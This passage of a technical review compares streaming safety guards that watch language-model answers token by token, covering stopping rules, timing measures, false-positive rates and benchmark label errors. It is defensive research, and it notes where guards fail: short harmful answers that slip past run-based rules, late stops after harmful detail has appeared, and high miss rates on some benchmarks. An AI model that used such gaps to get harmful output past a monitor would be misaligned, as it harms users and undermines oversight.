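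It is also unclear whether the autoencoder is necessary. Mallagundla and Patel found that their topic monitors did about as well on the raw hidden states. The autoencoder's advantage was that it allowed smaller monitors. With the larger Gemma model, monitors that used a fixed selection of autoencoder features needed 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters instead of 7.6 to 20.7 million. *NExT-Guard* doesn't compare autoencoder features with raw hidden states for detecting harm. Cunningham and colleagues' scoring layer works on raw hidden states with one label per exchange, so a guard can avoid token labels without an autoencoder.

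### A lead that comes from one dataset

*NExT-Guard* compares its method with three streaming guards: the Streaming Content Monitor, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream. An answer counts as flagged if the guard flags it at any token. The table gives F1 scores on the answers in three public datasets, and the last row shows the full-answer guard that NExT-Guard is built on.

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
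|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, finished answers | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |

NExT-Guard's 7.3-point lead over the best streaming rival comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, it averages 82.1, about the same as its streaming rivals, which average between 81.9 and 83.7. That is still a respectable result for a method that uses no token labels.

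The SafeRLHF figure is hard to interpret. *NExT-Guard* attributes such gains to information in the guard's hidden states that its verdicts don't reflect. But the guard's verdicts are better than NExT-Guard's on the other two datasets, so this explanation would have to apply to SafeRLHF alone. The calibration set may have included SafeRLHF's training data, in which case the chosen features could reflect that dataset's criteria for unsafe content.

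Other published results are inconclusive. Lenin and colleagues list the Qwen Team's SafeRLHF results for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which range from 62.8 to 67.6 and roughly agree with the table. *PGuard* reports 93.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 80.0 for NExT-Guard, which reverses the table's ranking. Both tests are called SafeRLHF, but they probably used different answers or labels.

*NExT-Guard* gives no false-positive rates, but *PGuard* reports them from a test by a rival team at Alibaba, which made Qwen3Guard. The table shows the share of safe answers that each guard flagged. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, while Alpaca and WildChat represent ordinary use. The test doesn't include Kelp.

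| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 29.9% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

NExT-Guard rarely flags Alpaca's everyday answers, but it flags more than half of the safe answers in XSTest. This would make sense if many of its features respond to a dangerous subject whether or not the answer is harmful. *NExT-Guard* claims that guards with token-level training react to keywords, but Qwen3Guard-Stream flags far fewer of the safe XSTest answers despite their alarming vocabulary.

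The rival team had to choose NExT-Guard's settings because no official ones were available, and it used the ordinary Qwen3-8B instead of a guard model. A higher threshold would reduce the false positives. Still, the reproduction doesn't look badly broken, because its F1 scores on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 were 77 and 78, a few points below the range that *NExT-Guard* reports for the same base model. Its average over eight datasets was only 63, compared with 78 for the Streaming Content Monitor and 83 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its two lowest scores were 40 on WildGuard and 18 on XSTest. Both datasets consist mostly of safe answers, and *NExT-Guard* includes neither in its own comparison.

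### Fine-tuning on cut-off answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, worked on a different problem. They wanted a Korean guard that reaches the same verdict on partial text as on finished text. To build it, they subtracted the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3, a guard made from it. They then added the difference to a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training in Korean:

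$$\theta_{\text{TGM}} = \theta_{\text{Korean}} + (\theta_{\text{guard}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The result, called the Target Guard Model (TGM), gains much of the guard's behaviour without new training. Fine-tuning on prefixes is a separate, later step.

For this step, the researchers cut each answer after 100 characters, after 200, and so on up to the full text. The prefixes get onset labels with a resolution of 100 characters. If the phishing message begins at character 250, for example, the first two prefixes are safe and all later ones are unsafe. The paper doesn't explain how they located the harm. They discarded answers whose labels would have switched back to safe, then removed prefixes from the larger class until each class had about 14,800. The guard receives only the answer, so it can't learn the prompt shortcut.

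In use, the guard classifies the partial answer after every 100 characters. Lee and colleagues tested several versions of it on 7,342 Korean answers, half of them safe.

| Guard | Safe answers flagged, finished | Safe answers flagged, streamed | Unsafe answers missed, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.08% | 0.54% | 24.7% |
| TGM, no fine-tuning | 0.41% | 2.56% | 11.7% |
| TGM, fine-tuned on finished answers | 0.93% | 38.95% | 0.2% |
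| TGM, fine-tuned on prefixes | 0.82% | 1.14% | 2.1% |

Fine-tuning on prefixes instead of finished answers cut streaming false positives from 38.95% to 1.14%, while misses rose by about two percentage points. On a second, public set of 29,146 answers, false positives fell from 79.50% to 0.87% and misses rose from 0.03% to 3.49%. The prefix-trained guard's F1 differed by less than 0.05 points between finished and streamed text on both sets.

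Li and colleagues' experiment on FineHarm left open whether the extra false positives come from unfinished text or from judging an answer many times, and these results help answer that. The safe answers in Lee and colleagues' main test had fewer than three prefixes each on average. If the guard fine-tuned on finished answers had been as accurate on every prefix as on finished text, repeated checks could have raised its false-positive rate from 0.93% to less than 3%. The rate rose to almost 39%, so nearly all of the increase must come from the unfinished text. Korean may make this worse, because negation in Korean usually comes near the end of a sentence. A refusal that repeats the user's request can look like agreement if the text breaks off before the negation.

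However, guards without prefix training don't always fail this way. Llama Guard 3 and the original TGM flagged few streamed safe answers, although they missed many more of the unsafe ones. The instability appeared after fine-tuning on finished Korean answers, perhaps because the guard learned to depend on something that appears only near the end of safe answers.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of training on prefixes. Lee and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The version fine-tuned on finished answers missed so few unsafe answers that a higher threshold might have removed many of its false alarms while missing only a few more unsafe answers. Cutting up the answers also gave the prefix-trained version about three times as many training examples.

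A third test used 108 harmless answers containing alarming words. When the answers were streamed, the prefix-trained version allowed 106 of them and the other version allowed only 29. But according to the results table, only the prefix-trained version had also learned from examples of needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to gut a fish. The researchers trained it on those examples as complete texts, so training on prefixes can't explain the whole difference.

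### Answers that begin alike

Neither paper reports results for safe and unsafe answers that begin the same way. Some answers in *NExT-Guard*'s datasets may share a prompt, but its F1 scores don't compare them, and all 300 answers in its timing test are unsafe. In that test, NExT-Guard's first alarms had roughly the same distribution over the length of the answers as the onsets that people had marked. This is encouraging, but early alarms in some answers could offset late ones in others. Without safe answers that share those openings, the tests cannot show that the method would stop the ready-to-send phishing message and let the warning signs through. Lenin and colleagues' matched-pair test would check this directly.

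Lee and colleagues come a little closer, since their two large test sets contain safe and unsafe answers to the same kinds of harmful question. But a refusal may differ from an unsafe answer from the first word. For training, the researchers deliberately chose safe answers that were easy to tell from unsafe ones, so the guard had little practice with harmless explanations that resemble harmful ones.

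NExT-Guard is useful when token labels are unavailable, although Kelp also works without them, using one label per answer. Prefix fine-tuning makes verdicts on partial text more stable, but someone has to find roughly where the harm begins. Builders need to choose the right examples to stop a guard from confusing answers that begin alike, and both methods could use matched pairs for this.

Testing this change on NExT-Guard would require only choosing its 32 features again from matched pairs, with no retraining of the guard, and then measuring false positives on XSTest. Currently, a feature that responds to phishing as a subject gets a high score if the unsafe calibration answers discuss phishing and most of the safe ones don't. *NExT-Guard* claims that a large enough calibration set averages out irrelevant content, but a larger set doesn't average out a subject that correlates with the label.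 If every deceptive message had a safe counterpart about phishing, the feature would reach similar values in both groups and its score would fall towards zero, while a feature that responds to text addressed to a victim could keep its high score.

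## When to stop, and how to measure whether the guard stopped rightly

A trained guard scores every token, but the application still needs a rule for deciding from those scores when to stop. The same guard can cut off a harmless answer under one rule and let a harmful one through under another.

### From scores to a decision

Sharma and colleagues use the simplest rule, which stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds a threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a rule known as debouncing, under which Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial.

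Cunningham and colleagues smooth the logits in use as well as in training. Their moving average $e_t$ mixes each new logit $z_t$ with the previous average:

$$e_t = (1-a)\,e_{t-1} + a\,z_t$$

A small $a$ makes the average slow to react. When the final system passes an exchange to its stronger classifier, it decides using a weighted sum of the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the scoring layer and 0.45 for the classifier.

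Lenin and colleagues combine two conditions. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer at the first token where

$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1},\,p_t) \ge 0.70.$$

The first condition is meant for short, blatant compliance and the second for answers that drift into harm.

To compare the rules, take an invented answer of twelve tokens. Harm begins at token 8, and token 4 has a false spike.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
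|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The next table shows where each rule stops this answer. The last column is for a different answer, a single harmful token with a score of 0.98. The token might be "Yes" when a user asks whether a named person lives at a certain address.

| Rule | Stops at | Timing | One-token harmful answer |
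|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 0.90 | Token 4 | Before the harm | Caught |
| Two in a row at 0.50, as in Qwen3Guard-Stream | Token 9 | One token after the onset | Missed |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Token 10 | Two tokens after | Caught |
| Moving average above 0.50, with $a = 0.25$ | Token 11 | Three tokens after | Caught if the average starts at this token |
| Three in a row at 0.675, as in the multilingual HaloGuard | Token 11 | Three tokens after | Missed |

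The 0.50 for Qwen3Guard-Stream is a simplification, because that guard chooses among three classes. The settings for the moving average are invented to suit a short example. At the spike, the average rises only from 0.06 to 0.19 (converted back to a probability), which is too little to stop the answer, but it also rises slowly when the real harm begins. HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't stop at this spike either, but it would have stopped the answer at token 4 if the spike had been 0.98.

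Requiring a longer run of high scores before stopping reduces false alarms very quickly if the errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a safe answer of 600 tokens score too high. A rule that requires one high score would stop the answer 99.8% of the time. A rule that requires two in a row would stop it about 5.8% of the time, and one that requires three in a row about 0.06%. But real false alarms tend to come in clusters. If the guard misreads a whole passage and scores twenty tokens in a row too high, all three rules would wrongly stop the answer.

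A rule that needs three high scores cannot stop a harmful answer of two tokens, however certain the guard is. Lenin and colleagues warn that rules based on long runs or averages score well on benchmarks with long unsafe answers, and that the overall F1 hardly shows the weakness because short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. For the English guard, they therefore considered only rules that can fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Even so, HaloGuard 2.0 catches a one-token answer only if it scores at least 0.975. They acknowledge that the multilingual guard cannot catch such an answer at all, because it needs three high scores in a row.

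They chose the two thresholds by trying values in steps of 0.025 on the six benchmarks, and used the same pair for all six. A separate threshold for each benchmark would have raised the average F1 by about three points, but in deployment there is no way to know which benchmark a request resembles.

*SentGuard* needs no such rule because it gives a verdict on each sentence. Its strict setting, used in most of its streaming tests, stops the answer when text is labelled "uncertain" or "unsafe", while its loose setting stops it only for "unsafe" text. The guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, which keeps the delay small. In a simulation, the checks added 36 milliseconds to an average answer at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model had waited for every verdict.

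### What an F1 score leaves out

Most published comparisons between guards rely on F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unsafe answers the guard flags, $FP$ is the number of safe answers it flags, and $FN$ is the number of unsafe answers it misses. The formula does not depend on when the guard flags an answer.

F1 on finished text also leaves out false alarms on prefixes. In *SentGuard*'s tests, the full-answer guard WildGuard reached an F1 of 95.4 on the finished answers in StreamSafe. The test set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe answers, so a guard with that score can have wrongly flagged at most about 50 safe answers, or 7%. When WildGuard judged the same answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. A company that chose it for its F1 and ran it on each sentence would interrupt nearly half of the safe answers of this kind.

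Matched-pair accuracy exposes the prompt shortcut, which F1 can hide, but it ignores timing as well.

### Measuring the delay

The most direct measure of timing is the delay, $t^* - o$, where $t^*$ is the token at which the guard fires and $o$ is the onset. A negative delay means the guard stopped too early, and a positive delay means it stopped too late. The mean delay can mislead because early and late alarms cancel out. If half the alarms come 40 tokens early and half come 40 tokens late, the mean is zero although every alarm is badly timed.

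Recall at the onset avoids this by counting an alarm only if it falls in a short window after the onset. For example, with a window of 16 tokens and ten unsafe answers that open harmlessly, a guard might fire before the onset in four answers, within the window in three, after it in two and never in one. Its ordinary recall would be 90%, but its recall at the onset would be 30%. The early and late counts are worth publishing too, because the four early alarms suggest the guard would also stop safe answers with similar openings, and the two late ones show users would see harmful text.

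Both measures work only if people can agree on where the unsafe content begins, so the Qwen Team's annotators marked sentences instead of tokens. Besides ordinary answers, the team tested 569 outputs in which a model reasons before answering. Reasoning is less orderly, and the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 66.8% of cases. The team calls this near real-time detection, but 128 tokens is roughly a hundred words, enough for a complete phishing message.

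### SentGuard's measures and results

*SentGuard* counts in sentences instead of tokens. If $f_j$ is the first sentence at which the guard flags unsafe answer $j$ (infinite if it never does), then

$$\text{Detection@}K = \frac{\text{number of unsafe answers with } f_j \le K}{\text{number of unsafe answers}}.$$

The streaming false-positive rate is the share of safe answers the guard flags at any prefix. The mean first detection sentence averages $f_j$ over the unsafe answers the guard catches.

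That average has to be read together with the misses, because it covers only the unsafe answers the guard caught. A guard that flags nine of ten unsafe answers in the first sentence and misses the tenth has a mean of 1.0. If it also caught the tenth, but only in sentence 11, the mean would worsen to 2.0 even though the guard had improved.

Detection@K has a more serious weakness because it counts from the start of the answer. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a guard that flags it there gets no credit at $K = 2$, while one that flags the harmless first sentence gets full credit. The streaming false-positive rate can reveal such early flags, but only if the test's safe answers open the same way as its unsafe ones.

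The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard's false-positive rate on StreamSafe follows from its published average.

| Benchmark | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: safe answers flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream: safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
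| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

SentGuard catches more unsafe answers early than the other guard on every benchmark, and its average false-positive rate is lower. This is a good result because a guard that just flagged answers more readily would normally flag more safe ones too. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard leads by 36 points in early detection, while its false-positive rate is only half a point higher. Its largest lead, on StreamSafe, is less surprising because SentGuard was trained on that dataset and the other guard was not.

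It is harder to say whether the early alarms were well timed. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 94.4% of the unsafe answers within six sentences, but its F1 was only 80.0 when it judged each finished answer once. If it flagged no more safe answers in that test than in the streaming one, as is presumably the case, it caught at most about 82% of the unsafe answers. It would then have raised an alarm on a prefix but passed the complete text for roughly one unsafe answer in eight. The developers may have counted "uncertain" as unsafe in only one of the tests. Otherwise, some of the early detections were alarms that the guard would have dropped after processing the rest of the answer.

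*SentGuard* also reports that the guard had read only 4.7% of the average unsafe WildGuardTest answer when it fired. This figure again counts from the start of the answer, so it measures how much writing the guard prevents, not how quickly it reacts once harm appears. The developers could measure reaction speed with their own data, because their StreamSafe annotations mark the first sentence that contains unsafe evidence.

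### What the user has already seen

A late stop matters only if the text before it was useful to an attacker, and counting tokens or sentences does not measure that. Cunningham and colleagues grade attacks with a rubric, a list of the details a harmful answer would contain. An answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the points a model without safeguards would earn. Their test of scoring layers applied the rubric to the entire answer but counted an attack as stopped whenever the classifier fired, which they note may understate how many attacks succeed.

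The remedy is to cut each answer where the guard fired and grade only what came before. Suppose a model without safeguards scores 12 points, and the guard stops an answer after the user has received 7 points' worth of detail. This would usually count as a successful defence, even though the truncated answer passes the threshold for harm. Two guards with the same delay can differ widely on this check, because sixteen tokens containing the one missing step of a procedure matter more than the same number spent on a deceptive greeting.

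### HaloGuard 2.0's errors by benchmark

Lenin and colleagues publish both error rates for each of their six benchmarks. The arrows lead from the first guard to the released one.

| Benchmark | Share of answers that are unsafe | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers missed | F1 of the released guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% | 96.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% | 81.7 |
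| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% | 83.0 |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% | 85.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% | 71.9 |

The two guards used different stopping rules, so some of the change may come from the rule rather than the training. The first guard fired on one score of 0.91 or three in a row at 0.86.

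Similar F1 scores can hide very different false positive rates. The released guard's F1 scores on XSTest-Response and Aegis 2.0 are less than two points apart and its miss rates are similar, but it flags safe answers five times as often on Aegis 2.0. The F1 scores stay close because the datasets have different mixes of safe and unsafe answers. XSTest-Response has so few unsafe answers that about 20 false alarms on 368 safe ones noticeably lower the score. Aegis 2.0 has many more unsafe answers, so the guard's correct detections outweigh about 113 false alarms.

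F1 on WildGuardTest rose by 13 points, entirely because the guard flagged fewer safe answers. False alarms fell from about 198 to 69. Misses rose slightly, from about 81 to 85, and the guard still lets through almost a third of the harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues make this benchmark the main target of their next round of corrective data.

On Aegis 2.0, by contrast, the corrective data cut misses by two-thirds and left false positives almost unchanged. Lenin and colleagues note that this happened on no other benchmark, but they don't explain why. The guard may still misjudge the kinds of safe answer common in Aegis 2.0, or the benchmark may label as safe some answers that the researchers' constitution forbids.

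The HarmBench row also shows that even the first guard did not judge by the prompt alone. All the prompts in that benchmark ask for harmful behaviour, but the guard flagged none of the roughly 200 safe answers. Many of those answers are probably refusals, which it could recognise from their opening words.

The overall rates, 14.3% for false positives and 19.5% for misses, depend heavily on SafeRLHF. That dataset supplies almost half of the 12,347 answers and accounts for about 52% of the false positives and 60% of the misses. A company whose traffic looks more like XSTest-Response should expect quite different results.

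### Wrong labels and different policies

Some of these errors are due to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors and attributed 19.4% of them, about 603 answers, to wrong labels. If all the errors came from the six benchmarks, their review implies that nearly 5% of the benchmarks' labels are wrong.

The review is not enough to correct the released guard's error rate, because it covered only answers on which the guard and the label disagreed. Where both were wrong in the same way, the answer counted as correct and nobody checked it, so fixing those labels would add errors. Subtracting a fifth of the guard's roughly 2,080 errors would remove about 400 and lower the share of answers it gets wrong from 16.8% to 13.6%, but it would leave out those added errors. The reviewers also judged by their own constitution, and the published shares do not separate false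 positives from misses.

Wrong labels do the most damage when the true false-positive rate is low. Let $f$ be the true rate, $r$ the share of harmful answers the guard catches, and $m$ the share of answers labelled safe that are really harmful. The measured rate is then

$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,f + m\,r.$$

If $f$ is 0.05%, $r$ is 80% and $m$ is 2%, the measured false positive rate is about 1.6%, more than thirty times the true rate. Nearly all the apparent false positives would be harmful answers that the guard rightly flagged.

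Differences of policy, which account for 18.1% of the reviewed errors, are harder to correct because neither side has made a mistake. In the Qwen Team's results, when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream treats controversial prompts as safe instead of unsafe, its F1 rises from 70.0 to 81.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and falls from 85.9 to 75.5 on Aegis. The guard itself is the same, so these shifts reflect only how well its policy matches each benchmark's. On English answers, the choice shifts the streaming guards' scores by 3.3 points at most, so policy differences explain less of the difference between guards there.

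### From benchmarks to real traffic

Benchmarks contain far more harmful and borderline text than ordinary use, so their results are a poor measure of how often a guard will interrupt ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's 0.05% flag rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system ran as a shadow deployment, which typically means a classifier scores exchanges without intervening.

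They contrast this with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but that system had a different constitution. The improvement is much smaller against their own rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The two systems in between, the exchange classifier and the first two-stage version, had refusal rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final system's. These systems protected different versions of Claude, so differences of a hundredth of a percentage point may come from the traffic.

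A flag rate is not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges really are attacks. If a share $\pi$ of all exchanges is harmful, the flag rate is

$$F = \pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges. If 450 of those are attacks, the false-positive rate is about 0.005%, and if only 10 are, it is about 0.049%. As long as attacks are rare, the flag rate sets an upper limit on the average false-positive rate, but it does not show whether one flag in ten is mistaken or nearly all are. It also does not show how many attacks the guard misses, since a guard that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every attack.

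A low average false-positive rate can hide frequent interruptions in chemistry, as with the 2025 classifiers. Suppose that 400 of the 500 flags are false, and that all 400 fall on advanced chemistry, which makes up 5,000 of the million exchanges. The guard then stops 8% of safe answers in advanced chemistry, although its average false-positive rate is only 0.04%.

Benchmarks are too small to confirm very low false-positive rates. If a guard flagged none of the 368 safe answers in XSTest-Response, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.8% (at 95% confidence). Flagging none of the 6,359 safe answers in Lenin and colleagues' six benchmarks would only just establish a rate of at most 0.05%, and only if every label was right.

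A company can estimate its real false-positive rate by having people review a random sample of flagged exchanges. If 150 out of 200 are harmless and the guard flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the false-positive rate is about 0.04%. Estimating the rate for chemistry requires a separate sample of chemistry exchanges. If they make up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample of 5,000 exchanges will contain only about 25.
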